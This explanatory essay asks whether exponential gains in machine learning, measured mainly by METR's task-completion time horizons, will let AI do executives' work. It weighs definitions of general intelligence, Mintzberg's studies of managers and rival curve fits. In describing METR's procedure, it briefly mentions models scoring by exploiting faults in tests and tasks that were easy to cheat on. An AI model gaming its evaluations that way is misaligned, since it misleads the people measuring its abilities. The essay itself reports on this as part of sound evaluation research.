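# Will Exponential Progress in Machine Learning Produce AI That Can Do the Work of Executives?

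## The claim and what it would have to show

Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) in which programmers supply data and a training procedure adjusts the program until its outputs fit, so that programmers do not write out the rules themselves. *Self-Driving Corporations?*, by the legal scholars Armour and Eidenmüller (2020), describes this as reversing the logic of older "expert systems", which derived answers from rules and data, because machine learning derives the rules from data and answers. For years, each program made this way could do only one thing, such as recognise images, play Go or sort documents. Machine learning has since produced large language models, which learn to predict the next word in enormous quantities of text and can then write, calculate, program and converse. An agent is an AI model that pursues a goal over many steps, using tools such as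 a computer terminal. Researchers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with an agreed method of scoring.

Scores on many benchmarks have risen quickly. Some people argue from this that machine learning may still be strong only at particular tasks, but is improving so fast that it will soon match the general intelligence needed to run an organisation.

Some of these words need fixing before anyone can test the argument. Narrow machine learning means systems trained from data that do well on particular kinds of task but not across the whole range that people handle. General intelligence means the ability to learn and perform the full range of thinking tasks that people can, including unfamiliar ones. An executive task is a decision at the top of an organisation, such as setting strategy, dividing resources or settling a conflict between departments. (Psychologists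 use "executive function" for something else, the control a person has over their own attention and impulses.)

### Three premises

The argument needs a premise about the past, a premise about the future and a premise about what the measurements mean.

The growth premise is that capability has been growing exponentially, meaning by a constant factor in each period of time. A score that gains ten points every year may be rising fast, but its growth is linear. The premise fails if a straight line, or a curve that has already begun to flatten, fits the data better than an exponential curve does. It can also fail if there is no suitable unit for measuring capability. Most benchmarks report a percentage, which cannot exceed 100, so a test for exponential growth needs a measure with no upper limit, such as the length of task a model can finish.

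The continuation premise is that exponential growth will last long enough to reach executive work. Past data cannot prove this, since an S-shaped curve looks exponential in its early part. Evidence on what drives the growth can make the premise more or less likely, and a lasting slowdown short of the goal would refute it. Much of the argument's appeal comes from this premise, because under steady exponential growth a large error about how hard the job is changes the forecast date only slightly. If capability now stands at C, doubles every d months and must reach a threshold T, the wait is d × log₂(T/C) months. If the true threshold is ten times higher than assumed and the doubling time is six months, the error adds 3.3 doublings, or about 20 months. Under linear growth, the same error could multiply the wait tenfold or more.

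All of that assumes the carry-over premise, that gains on the tasks researchers measure bring gains on executive tasks. The premise fails if benchmark scores keep rising while the same models make no better decisions in realistic business settings. The AI researcher François Chollet gave a reason to doubt it. As *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) summarises his position, benchmark performance measures skill, and a developer can produce skill with enough training data without producing any general capacity to reason. The objection is strongest where the training data resemble the test but the job differs from both.

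Refuting a premise would defeat the argument, but its conclusion could still be true. Machines could come to do executive work through steady, modest progress, or through a breakthrough that could not be predicted from past trends. They could also do parts of the work without general intelligence.

### Which general intelligence?

How far machine learning has to go depends on the definition of the goal, and the definitions in use measure different things.

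*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that equals or exceeds a well-educated adult in the range and quality of its thinking. It scores AI on ten equally weighted abilities taken from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists based on a century of test results. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%, though newer models have superseded both. Percentages are a limited way to track such progress, because a score that has doubled to 57% cannot double again. The unevenness across abilities matters more for executive work. GPT-5 earned full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing, but zero for storing new long-term memories, which anyone running a firm from one quarter to the next would need to do. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that their score does not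 directly predict automation.

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Applying that definition requires evidence about jobs, which an exam cannot provide. Chollet defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills, given what the system already knows and how much experience it has had, so a high score earned through vast practice counts for little. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) rejects the definitions of Chollet and of Hendrycks and colleagues as inconsistent, on the grounds that they model generality on human thinking, which is not very general.

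Whether current systems count as AGI depends on the definition. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, used evidence from 2024 and 2025 to test one stylised claim against several families of definition. The claim was that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. It passed where the definition counted task performance, but failed under the definitions based on psychological testing and skill acquisition. The result under the economic definition was undetermined, for lack of evidence that AI was replacing labour. One person chose the definitions and did all the scoring, so the exercise is more a demonstration than a measurement, and newer models would change some of the results.

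In September 2026, after OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman said that he personally thought so too. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither named a definition. Astra scored 62.7% in the standard set-up of ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark in Chollet's spirit that puts an agent in an unfamiliar environment without instructions, and 99.9% in a set-up that preserved its reasoning between steps. The gap to people in skill acquisition has therefore nearly closed on this test, though the organisation behind it cautions that a perfect score would not prove AGI. Astra also scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, but only 41.4% on AutomationBench, a test of office automation. Whether it meets a definition of AGI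 based on economically valuable work is still open.

Others think current systems are already generally intelligent by any reasonable standard. Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks take this view in a February 2026 commentary in *Nature*, as reported in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (2026), distinguishes how many kinds of thing a system can do from how well it does them, which resolves part of the disagreement. A pocket calculator is superhuman at a narrow task, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate. Running an organisation requires both range and quality. A model could be called "general" for its range alone and still be a poor chief executive, so the question has to be decided by evidence about executive tasks rather than by the label.

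### The argument from missing data

Armour and Eidenmüller made an early and careful case that executives were safe from replacement by AI for the time being. They start from supervised learning, which they say made up about 95% of machine-learning applications at the time. In supervised learning, people label past cases with the right answers, the program finds the combination of features that best predicts those answers, and its developers then test it on new cases. This works only if there are many past cases and they resemble the new ones. For instance, many developers trained their programs on the emails of the bankrupt energy company Enron because the collection was large and public. But the emails were nearly twenty years old and written in the American business idiom of their day, which limited their use in other settings.

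Armour and Eidenmüller derived a rule from these two requirements about which questions suit machine learning. Good candidates are generic questions that recur often, such as which sales leads to follow or how a court is likely to decide a dispute, rather than questions that are rare or specific to one firm. A large company can train a model on its own records to answer firm-specific questions, but only if it has enough of those records. Most strategic questions at the top of a firm are both rare and specific to it, so machine learning can't directly help with them. They concluded that AI of that generation would not replace humans in the "C-suite", the group of chief officers.

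Reinforcement learning did not solve this problem. In this method a program learns by trial and error from a reward, as DeepMind's AlphaGo did by playing many games of Go against itself. A designer must specify the entire structure of rewards, which is rarely possible outside games. Armour and Eidenmüller also warn that if a firm tries anyway, turnover and share price crowd out ethical implications and long-term risks, because the program can only pursue outcomes that someone can measure.

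They were equally doubtful about extrapolation. Progress in AI, they wrote, had been "neither smooth nor linear". They meant that bursts of advance had been followed by disappointment and loss of funding, not that progress was exponential, and they thought no one could project a path to general intelligence from that record. Although they doubted that AI would soon do a chief executive's work, they expected that some companies with very limited functions, such as one that operates a single self-driving taxi, might soon run themselves without a chief executive, before general intelligence arrives. A program could run such a business if it were superhuman at the few decisions required, even if it were poor at everything else.

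Language models have since overturned part of the technical case. A firm no longer needs a labelled collection of similar cases before it can ask a machine a question. Models trained to predict text can do things nobody directly trained them to do. In Musser's article, Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google attributes this to the amount of knowledge about the world that predicting text requires. He says the set of possible requests "becomes open-ended". Reinforcement learning has also spread from games to mathematics and programming, where a computer can check each attempt.

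The rest of Armour and Eidenmüller's argument stands. Training still requires a reward that someone can specify. Mathematics and programming provide one, but no automatic check exists for whether a firm should buy its rival. Nor has anyone compiled a record of comparable strategic decisions and how each turned out. A language model will answer any strategic question, but their argument now casts doubt on whether the answer is good and how anyone would find out.

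### Sceptics and believers

Lawyers by then disagreed about whether this kind of obstacle was permanent. Petrin's *Corporate Management in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, posted on the Oxford Business Law Blog in April 2019, divided managers' work into administrative work, which is routine, and judgement work, which takes creative, analytical, strategic and interpersonal skill. Petrin found no one who disputed that machines would take over the administrative work. In judgement work, "sceptics" expected people to keep their advantage and to lead companies together with machines, while "believers" expected machines to match people and then surpass them.

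Petrin sided with the believers. He found it harder to believe that humans will always be superior in some areas than to imagine machines that beat them at everything, and he cited experts who thought highly advanced machine intelligence possible in 20 to 30 years. This is a decent argument that humans won't stay superior forever, but it gives little support to the further claim, based on exponential growth, that machines will surpass them soon. A sceptic can accept all of it and still expect human judgement to prevail for decades.

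The division of labour is also not clear-cut. Petrin lists the allocation of resources among the routine administrative tasks, but departments often fight over budgets, which suggests that the task is not routine. The best-known study of what managers do doesn't class it as routine either.

### What executives do all day

In the 1960s the management scholar Henry Mintzberg spent a week observing each of five American chief executives, who ran a consulting firm, a hospital, a school system, a technology company and a consumer goods manufacturer. Mintzberg (1970) explains in *Structured Observation as a Method to Study Managerial Work* that he developed his categories as he watched. Earlier researchers had given managers diaries with boxes to tick, he writes, and had learned only how often managers did what the researchers already supposed they did.

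He illustrated how he coded events with a composite morning, from 8.20 to lunch, in the life of a "Mr. M." Mr. M. hears of a fire in a plant. A request for federal research money needs his signature before it can go to Washington, and he signs it without reading it. He learns that people plan to protest at a coming meeting because they think the organisation forced out a colleague, and he warns the chairman. He gives a plaque to a man retiring after thirty years. The head of the Antwerp office has complained that the treasurer will not pay for an anniversary celebration, and Mr. M. backs the treasurer after hearing his side. He tells a vice-president to offer no more than ten million in a negotiation but to be ready to settle for twelve. After walking past the medical department, he telephones the controller to say that the department does not need its new wing.

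The 202 hours of real observation followed a similar pattern. About half of all activities (49%) lasted less than nine minutes, and only 10% lasted more than an hour. Of the time the five men spent talking with others, 40% went mainly to exchanging information and 21% to explicit decision-making (13% to strategy and 8% to negotiation). Mintzberg cautions that the categories record only the main purpose of each contact, and that much strategy was made in conversations he had filed under something else. *Managerial Work*, his 1971 article on the study, sorts the men's activities into ten roles and treats allocating resources and handling disturbances as decisions central to the job.

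Five men for five weeks is a small, old sample, but the findings have held up well. *Mintzberg was Right!* (1983) repeated the exercise with four top managers and supported the original in all important dimensions. Porter and Nohria (2018) followed 27 chief executives of large companies around the clock for 13 weeks. According to Fortune's (2018) report on that study, they spent 61% of their working hours face to face with other people and less than half (43%) on the agenda they had set themselves.

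### Six features to test

Together with Armour and Eidenmüller's account of what machine learning requires, these observations point to six features of executive work that might keep benchmark gains from carrying over to the job. Each feature is found in other jobs, but it is unusual for one job to combine all six. Human managers also find them hard, so a fair test would compare an AI with those managers rather than with an ideal decision-maker.

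The best-known part of an executive's work is making rare, strategic decisions, but Mintzberg's figures suggest that strategic work takes up less than half of an executive's hours. An AI could therefore take over most of an executive's day while the executive still made the most important decisions.

Executives' decisions are also hard to judge because feedback is late and noisy. It may take years to see whether a merger was worthwhile, and by then the economy and luck have also affected the result. Mintzberg's method could not capture this. He says in *The Manager's Job* that he chose a week because the pace and nature of the work interested him more than how issues unfolded over the long term. A test needs to run long enough for early choices to cause problems later, and to be repeated enough times to separate skill from chance.

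According to *Managerial Work*, most of what a manager knows never gets written down, and a language model learns from what people wrote down. What people say aloud is not reliable. Mintzberg gives the example of a manager who asks a colleague what he thinks of Martin for a job, when his real purpose may be to let Martin hear that he is under consideration. A benchmark that includes all the relevant facts in the question does not test whether an AI can uncover hidden information. A better one would require the AI to get facts from people, some of whom have reasons to withhold them.

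The firm's environment also changes, which makes old data a poor guide, as with the Enron emails. Rivals make this worse because they respond to what the firm does. Mintzberg saw news of such changes turn relaxed meetings into strategy sessions. Good performance in a fixed market is therefore weaker evidence that an AI can do executive work than good performance against rivals who adapt.

When interests conflict, it is unclear what counts as a good decision. Porter and Nohria, in *How CEOs Manage Time*, list shareholders, customers, employees, the board, the media and government among those a chief executive has to deal with. Petrin thinks AI would handle these conflicts better than people do, since it could pursue several objectives at once within set limits. Armour and Eidenmüller expect the measurable objectives to displace the others. All three agree that someone must first specify the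 goals. In the Antwerp quarrel, Mr. M. had no formula for weighing a branch office's morale against the treasurer's authority, and settling such questions was a large part of his job.

The last feature, personal responsibility, differs in kind from the other five. Mr. M. did not read the funding request, so his only contribution was the signature Washington required from a person who would answer for it. Better models might in time overcome rarity, delay, concealment, rivalry and even conflict, but they cannot by themselves acquire the standing to take the blame, because that depends on what owners, courts and legislators will accept.

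## The trend in the length of tasks AI can complete

The time horizon is the most often cited measure of AI capability that has no upper limit. It is the length of task, measured by how long skilled humans take, that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the measure in March 2025 in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025). Ordinary benchmarks could not compare models of very different strength, because GPT-2, from 2019, would fail every question on a test hard enough for a 2025 model. Human working time puts both models on one scale. The team later revised the paper to include newer models and retitled it *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, a narrower description that matters for any conclusions about executives.

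### From stopwatch to trend line

METR began with 170 tasks from three collections. HCAST supplied 97, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, which take a person between one minute and 30 hours. RE-Bench supplied seven machine-learning research problems that take about eight hours each. METR wrote the other 66, which take between one and 30 seconds, because the oldest models fail at everything longer.

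One of the shortest tasks, identifying which of four files is a shell script, takes a person three seconds. Looking up a simple fact on Wikipedia takes a minute, and writing a script that converts data from one format to another takes 56 minutes. One eight-hour task is to make a program for testing share-trading strategies run 30 times faster without breaking any of its functions. A computer scores every task.

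METR then paid skilled people to do the tasks and timed each attempt. These people had about five years' experience on average, and most had attended one of the world's top 100 universities. They made over 800 attempts, which took 2,529 hours in total. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts only, which limits the effect of one very slow person. On the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks, 286 of 558 attempts succeeded.

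Next, METR ran each model on the same tasks, about eight times per task. A model cannot use a computer by itself, so METR runs it in a "scaffold", a program that gives it tools and passes back the results. METR marks each run as a pass or a fail. Where a task has a continuous score, the pass mark represents human performance. In its current procedure, METR also has people review suspicious runs, in case the model got its score by exploiting a fault in the test.

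These results give each model a success rate on tasks of known length. Kwa and colleagues fit a curve to them:

p = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here p is the model's probability of success on a task that takes people time t. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a probability. The fitting procedure chooses h and β to match the model's record. When t equals h, the expression in brackets is zero and σ(0) is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. β sets how steeply p falls as tasks get longer.

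The last step is to plot the logarithm of h against each model's release date and fit a straight line. A straight line on a logarithmic scale means exponential growth, and its slope gives the doubling time.

### A worked example

For example, GPT-5, released in August 2025, has a 50% horizon of 137 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, according to METR scores that the forum user tdo (2025) passed on in *tdko's Shortform*. These two numbers are enough to recover the whole curve.

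An 80% chance means odds of 4 to 1. Since σ(x) corresponds to odds of e^x, the bracket at t = 25 must equal ln 4, which is about 1.39. That gives β × ln(137/25) ≈ 1.39. The logarithm of 137/25 is about 1.70, so β is about 0.8.

An eight-hour task takes 480 minutes, and ln(137/480) is about −1.25. Multiplying by 0.8 gives −1.0, and σ(−1.0) is about 0.27. The curve therefore predicts that GPT-5 would succeed at about 27% of eight-hour tasks like METR's.

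With β at 0.8, doubling the length of a task multiplies the odds of success by 0.57. The chance of success therefore falls slowly as tasks get longer, and GPT-5 would still have about a 9% chance at a 40-hour task. The same shallow slope makes high reliability very hard to reach. If the curve held that far, GPT-5 would be 99% reliable only on tasks of about half a minute. METR does not publish 99% horizons. On its running results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it explains that it would need many more tasks, all very short, and that a few faulty ones could change the result substantially.

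The 50% success rate is an average across tasks, not the chance of success on each one. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 succeeded every time at about a third, failed every time at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. So for many tasks a second attempt would not have helped. The horizon measures how long tasks take people, not how long an agent works on them. Agents typically finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

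### The record so far

The original paper estimated that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then among the best models, had a time horizon of about 50 minutes, and that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In the revised version, OpenAI's o3 reached about 110 minutes, and the fitted doubling time was 207 days (95% confidence interval 166 to 240). The endpoints alone give a similar rate, since the increase from GPT-2's two seconds to o3's 110 minutes amounts to 11.7 doublings in a little over six years.

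Kwa and colleagues also read samples of failed runs to see what had improved. In 12 of 31 failed runs, an early GPT-4 kept repeating an action that had already failed. OpenAI's later o1 did so in only two of 32, although it gave up too early in 16. The comparison is rough because o1 was failing at harder tasks, but it suggests that some of the gain came from models getting better at recovering from mistakes, which is useful in most kinds of work.

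In January 2026 METR replaced the task set. *Time Horizon 1.1* raised the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and the number lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31. It also removed or repaired tasks that were confusing or easy to cheat on. The table gives the 50% horizons of five models in minutes, before and after the change, with confidence intervals in brackets.

| Model | Original tasks | Revised tasks |
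|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 (2.5–10.3) | 3.5 (1.6–6.9) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 (28–94) | 60 (32–106) |
| o3 | 94 (48–165) | 121 (74–201) |
| GPT-5 | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) |

The estimate for the old model fell and those for the newer models rose, so the trend line became steeper. For models released since 2023, the doubling time fell from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty. The two calculations used mostly the same models, so the choice of tasks alone can change the measured doubling time by about a fifth.

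A few weeks later, METR began to run out of tasks long enough to test new models. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that METR first estimated the model's horizon at about 14.5 hours, then lowered the figure to 12.0 after correcting a mistake in the curve fitting. The confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at METR, warns against taking the number literally, because the test has few very long tasks, and a model that passes nearly all of them could be slightly or vastly better than the test requires.

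Cotra still thought the result was significant. In January she had guessed that the longest horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours, with only a 20% chance that it would be under about 15 hours. By early March she felt those forecasts were much too conservative.

In May METR added a notice to its page saying that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In June METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not put an upper limit on what the model could do. The results were consistent with the existing trend, and a little extra information from Anthropic supported that reading. METR still judged that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. The model sometimes misread subtle instructions, and on an open-ended research task it made poor choices about which measures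 of success to pursue and which information to put first.

METR's newest results come from a harder set of tasks. On 20 November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months and that public models reached up to 27 hours on new tasks with checkable answers. METR also added tasks that call for judgement, on which models did worse (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026).

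Adding the 27-hour figure to the older series would be a mistake. Claude Opus 4.5 was at 5.3 hours in late 2025, and growing from 5.3 to 27 hours in a year would mean doubling every five months, much slower than the rate METR reports. The most likely reason for the discrepancy is that an hour on the new tasks is harder for AI than an hour on the old ones.

Even so, the record supports the growth premise better than a sceptic in early 2025 might have expected. Extrapolating from 50 minutes in March 2025 with the seven-month doubling time gives about six hours by November 2026. The actual figure was more than four times that, on harder tasks. Whether an exponential curve describes these data better than the alternatives is disputed, but the simple extrapolation has so far been too slow.

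### Tasks that nobody timed

All these figures depend on knowing how long the tasks take people, and METR knows least about the longest ones. In the first set, researchers estimated the length of 21 HCAST tasks for which they had no timings. In the revised set, METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks lasting eight hours or more. For the others, it relied on experts' estimates or on how long testers took while checking that the tasks worked.

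Some errors in these estimates don't change how fast the trend rises. If every task took people half as long as METR estimated, every model's horizon would halve, and on a logarithmic scale the line would move down but keep the same slope. This is why Kwa and colleagues are more confident in the doubling time than in the horizon of any one model.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), an outside analysis, supports METR's estimates of the doubling time. It carried the uncertainty in how long people take to do the tasks through to the final results, and no variation of the analysis changed the doubling time by as much as 10%. The time horizons were much less stable. A systematic error in the human times as large as the usual difference between one person and another would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3, and accounting for people's failed attempts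 would raise them by 28% to 47%.

The dangerous errors are those that grow or shrink with the length of the task. Suppose METR's experts estimate one-hour tasks correctly but put a 20-hour task at 40 hours. The strongest models' horizons would then be too long while the weaker models' stayed correct, and progress would look faster than it was. Progress could also look too slow. ErnestScribbler points out that METR may have given the harder tasks to more skilled people, which would make those tasks look too short, and that only METR has the data to check.

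Kwa and colleagues probably found such an error when they applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, a well-known collection of real programming problems with completion times estimated by experts. Horizons on it doubled about every 70 days, compared with 143 days on METR's own tasks for models from 2024. They suspect the experts underestimated how long the easiest problems take an outsider. An error at only one end of the scale may therefore have halved the measured doubling time.

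The revised task set of January 2026 relied on estimates mainly for long tasks, in the range where the newest models' horizons fall. The slope since 2023 is therefore less certain than its confidence interval suggests. The scale itself is also open to question. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

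### Whose hours, and at what work

The people METR timed were skilled but new to each problem. METR compares them to a new employee or a freelance contractor, and warns that someone who already knew the project would be faster. In a small experiment, outside contractors took between 5 and 18 times as long to make repairs to METR's own software as its maintainers did. The AI agents did as well as their time horizons predicted when task length was measured by the contractors' times, but worse than predicted when it was measured by the maintainers' times.

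This matters for executives because much of their value lies in what they already know about the firm. If the same ratio applied to current models, a horizon of 27 hours measured in a newcomer's time would be between 1.5 and 5.4 hours measured in an insider's. The ratio comes from a handful of software repairs, which isn't enough evidence to establish it for management, where it could be larger.

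The tasks are also tidier than most work. METR makes them self-contained and gives them clear criteria for success. Kwa and colleagues note that they usually don't involve other people or agents, limited resources, a changing environment, or a need for high reliability. Several of these features make executive work hard. To see how much such features matter, Kwa and colleagues rated the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks for 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether the task was novel or took place in a changing environment. Models did worse on messier tasks than on tidier tasks of the same length. They struggled most when they lacked clear feedback or had to seek out information they needed.

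People have drawn opposite conclusions from this result. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* stresses that no model in the original paper succeeded at more than 30% of the messier half of the tasks. Kwa and colleagues stress that models were improving on those tasks about as fast as on the others, with no sign of a plateau. Both are right, and the argument from exponential growth depends more on the rate of improvement than on the level of performance. But even METR's messier tasks are tidy by office standards, since a computer can score them. METR later found that agents did substantially worse when it judged their work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically.

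METR has also applied the method outside software and found similar exponential trends, though horizons at any given date differ greatly between domains. It expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. This is partly because the time a task takes a person is an imperfect guide to how hard it is for AI. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) points out that AI fails at some simple spatial reasoning problems that take a person moments, but quickly completes other tasks that would take a person an extremely long time.

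The similar trends are the best support in METR's data for the carry-over premise. If horizons grow exponentially in field after field, a field where AI is weak today is just at an earlier point on a similar trend. But METR could not easily extend its method to executive tasks. The method needs tasks with a definite end and a pass mark, which several skilled people have each attempted from the same starting point. Nobody can give five chief executives the same merger and time how long each takes to get it right. There is already some evidence that horizons are shorter in less controlled conditions. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that the horizons OpenAI and Google measured on their own internal work are far shorter than those that forecasters infer from benchmarks.

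### Extrapolating to a working year

A doubling every 3.6 months is 3.3 doublings a year, or about tenfold growth. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on the economics of software, extends METR's earlier trend line to a series of natural milestones ending with a working year of 2,000 hours, and describes the resulting dates as an extrapolation and not a forecast. The same extrapolation from the November figures starts at 27 hours and reaches a working week of 40 hours in two months and a working month of 167 hours in about nine and a half. Reaching 2,000 hours requires 74-fold growth, or about 6.2 doublings, which would take about 22 months and end in the autumn of 2028.

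The original paper projected that AI would reach a one-month horizon between late 2028 and early 2031. With the new figures, the projected date is the autumn of 2027.

The target of 2,000 hours, or a working year, is reasonable to the extent that the pieces of an executive's work depend on each other. METR counts something as a long task only if nobody could easily split it into independent pieces, so a thousand one-hour mathematics problems are a one-hour task done a thousand times. About half of the activities that Mintzberg recorded lasted less than nine minutes, a task length that models passed long ago. But these activities affect each other over the year, because a promise made in a corridor in March limits what the executive can offer in a negotiation in June. Length is still a poor measure of how hard a decision is, since a chief executive can approve a disastrous merger in an afternoon.

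The extrapolation also rests on assumptions that each have a price in months, if horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months:

- It assumes that success half the time is enough. In the original data the 80% horizon was four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon and grew at the same rate. Waiting for 80% would add seven to nine months. Higher reliability would add more, but nobody has measured how much.
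- It treats a newcomer's hour as an insider's. If insiders are 5 to 18 times faster, as in METR's small experiment, matching an insider's working year takes another 8 to 15 months.
- It assumes that AI is as good at executive work as at software. If its horizon on executive tasks is now 100 times shorter, that adds two years.

All three corrections may apply at once. If reliability makes the true requirement five times harder, an insider's knowledge ten times and the change of field 100 times, together they make it 5,000 times harder. That adds about 12.3 doublings, or 44 months, which moves the date from the autumn of 2028 to the middle of 2032.

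The calculation depends most on two assumptions. The first is that whatever lengthens a model's time horizon on checkable software tasks also improves its executive decisions about strategy at the same rate. This can't be tested with METR's data, which contain no such decisions. The second is that the doubling time stays at 3.6 months. In the harder version of the calculation, horizons have to grow another 370,000-fold, which takes 18.5 doublings. That is a far larger increase than the one from GPT-2 to the models of November 2026. At the seven-month doubling time that METR first reported, it would take almost 11 years.

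## Whether the data show exponential growth

Every date in that extrapolation assumes that horizons have grown by a constant factor. METR's straight line on a logarithmic scale fits its frontier models with an R² of 0.98, so release date accounts for 98% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. The fit is close, but several other curves also resemble an exponential for years before diverging from it.

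### A logistic curve with its midpoint in the past

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, took METR's horizons for 15 frontier models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max of November 2025, and drew a different curve through them:

h = γ · σ(δ₁d + δ₂)

Here h is the horizon, d is the release date, σ is the same S-shaped function that METR uses for success rates, and γ, δ₁ and δ₂ are the fitted parameters. This is a logistic curve, which starts out exponential, climbs fastest in absolute terms at its midpoint, and levels off at the ceiling γ. METR had also tried a logistic curve and reported a midpoint far in the future. Ge and colleagues found a midpoint of 6 June 2025, eight months before their paper appeared. They interpret the steep gains since September 2024 as the nearly straight middle section of the curve.

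They compared the curves by mean squared error, the average of the squared gaps between each curve and the measured horizons. The logistic curve scored 27 and METR's exponential 340. The gaps must be in minutes, since all the horizons were only a few hours long, so the typical gap was about 5 minutes for the logistic and 18 for the exponential.

Ge and colleagues tested each curve on the same data they had used to draw it, which favours curves with more adjustable numbers. They also concede that the comparison is unfair, because METR had fitted its exponential to a different target. They consider both levelling off and continued exponential growth plausible.

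METR minimises the error in the logarithm of the horizon, so a miss counts by its ratio. Predicting four seconds when the answer is two seconds is as bad as predicting four hours when the answer is two hours. If the error is measured in squared minutes instead, the first miss is negligible and the second is enormous, so the last few models, which have the longest horizons, determine the shape of the curve.

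In a rough reconstruction, a logistic curve that passes through Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 56 minutes and reaches a midpoint of about 100 minutes on 6 June 2025 puts GPT-5 at 130 minutes, close to the measured 138. The same curve puts GPT-4 at about six seconds, though METR measured five minutes, and GPT-2 at a few millionths of a second, though METR measured two seconds. Those two misses add little to the error in minutes but are very large on a logarithmic scale.

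There may be good reason to give recent models more weight when predicting next year's horizon in hours. But the growth premise is that the horizon multiplies by a constant factor in each equal period, and a logarithmic scale is the right one for testing that. It also suits the measurement errors, which are roughly proportional to the horizon. *Clarifying limitations of time horizon* (METR 2026), a January note by Thomas Kwa, puts METR's usual error bars at about a factor of two in each direction, which means minutes for a weak model and hours for a strong one. GPT-5's interval on the original tasks ran from 68 to 281 minutes. With that much uncertainty, it hardly matters whether a curve passes within 5 minutes of the points or within 18.

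### The ceiling and the models that passed it

The simple logistic curve implied a ceiling of between three and four hours, a prediction that later data could refute. A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at its midpoint, which for this curve fell in June 2025. METR's scores, as relayed by tdo, were 92 minutes for o3 in April and 110 minutes for Grok 4 in July, so the curve stood at about 100 minutes in June.

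On 19 December 2025, METR had already published a higher figure, 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, a model that was not among the 15 Ge and colleagues used. The interval ran from under two hours to over 20, so that result alone could not refute the ceiling. In February 2026, METR estimated 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. The journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026) points out in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* that this was twice the estimate for the previous leader, GPT-5.2.

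METR changed its task set in between, which lengthened GPT-5's horizon by about half and o3's by a quarter, so a fair test has to adjust the ceiling. On the revised tasks it would be about 5.5 hours, and the interval for Opus 4.6 starts slightly lower, at 5.3 hours. *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, by Alexander Barry (METR, 2026), recalculated the model's horizon in many ways. The lowest result, 5 hours 9 minutes, was also below the ceiling. Barry obtained it by dropping the publicly available tasks, allowing for occasional failures on trivial ones and adjusting for noise in the human times. In March, then, the curve could still be defended, though with difficulty. In November, Kinniment and colleagues reported a horizon of 27 hours on harder tasks, about five times the converted ceiling, which rules out the curve.

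The data do not rule out other logistic curves, because anyone can fit a new one with a later midpoint. If someone doubles the ceiling and moves the midpoint one doubling time later, the early part of the curve stays the same, so no one can work out the ceiling from early data. METR says it did not fit a logistic curve because small changes in the data produce wildly different ceilings. It had also compared its exponential with a straight line and with a hyperbola, which goes to infinity at a fixed date, and found that both fitted much worse.

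Faster-than-exponential curves have had failures too. *AI 2027*, a widely read 2025 scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and others, included one, which a commenter on tdo's post read as implying an 80% horizon of four hours by the end of 2025. In February 2026, Opus 4.6 had an 80% horizon of little more than one hour.

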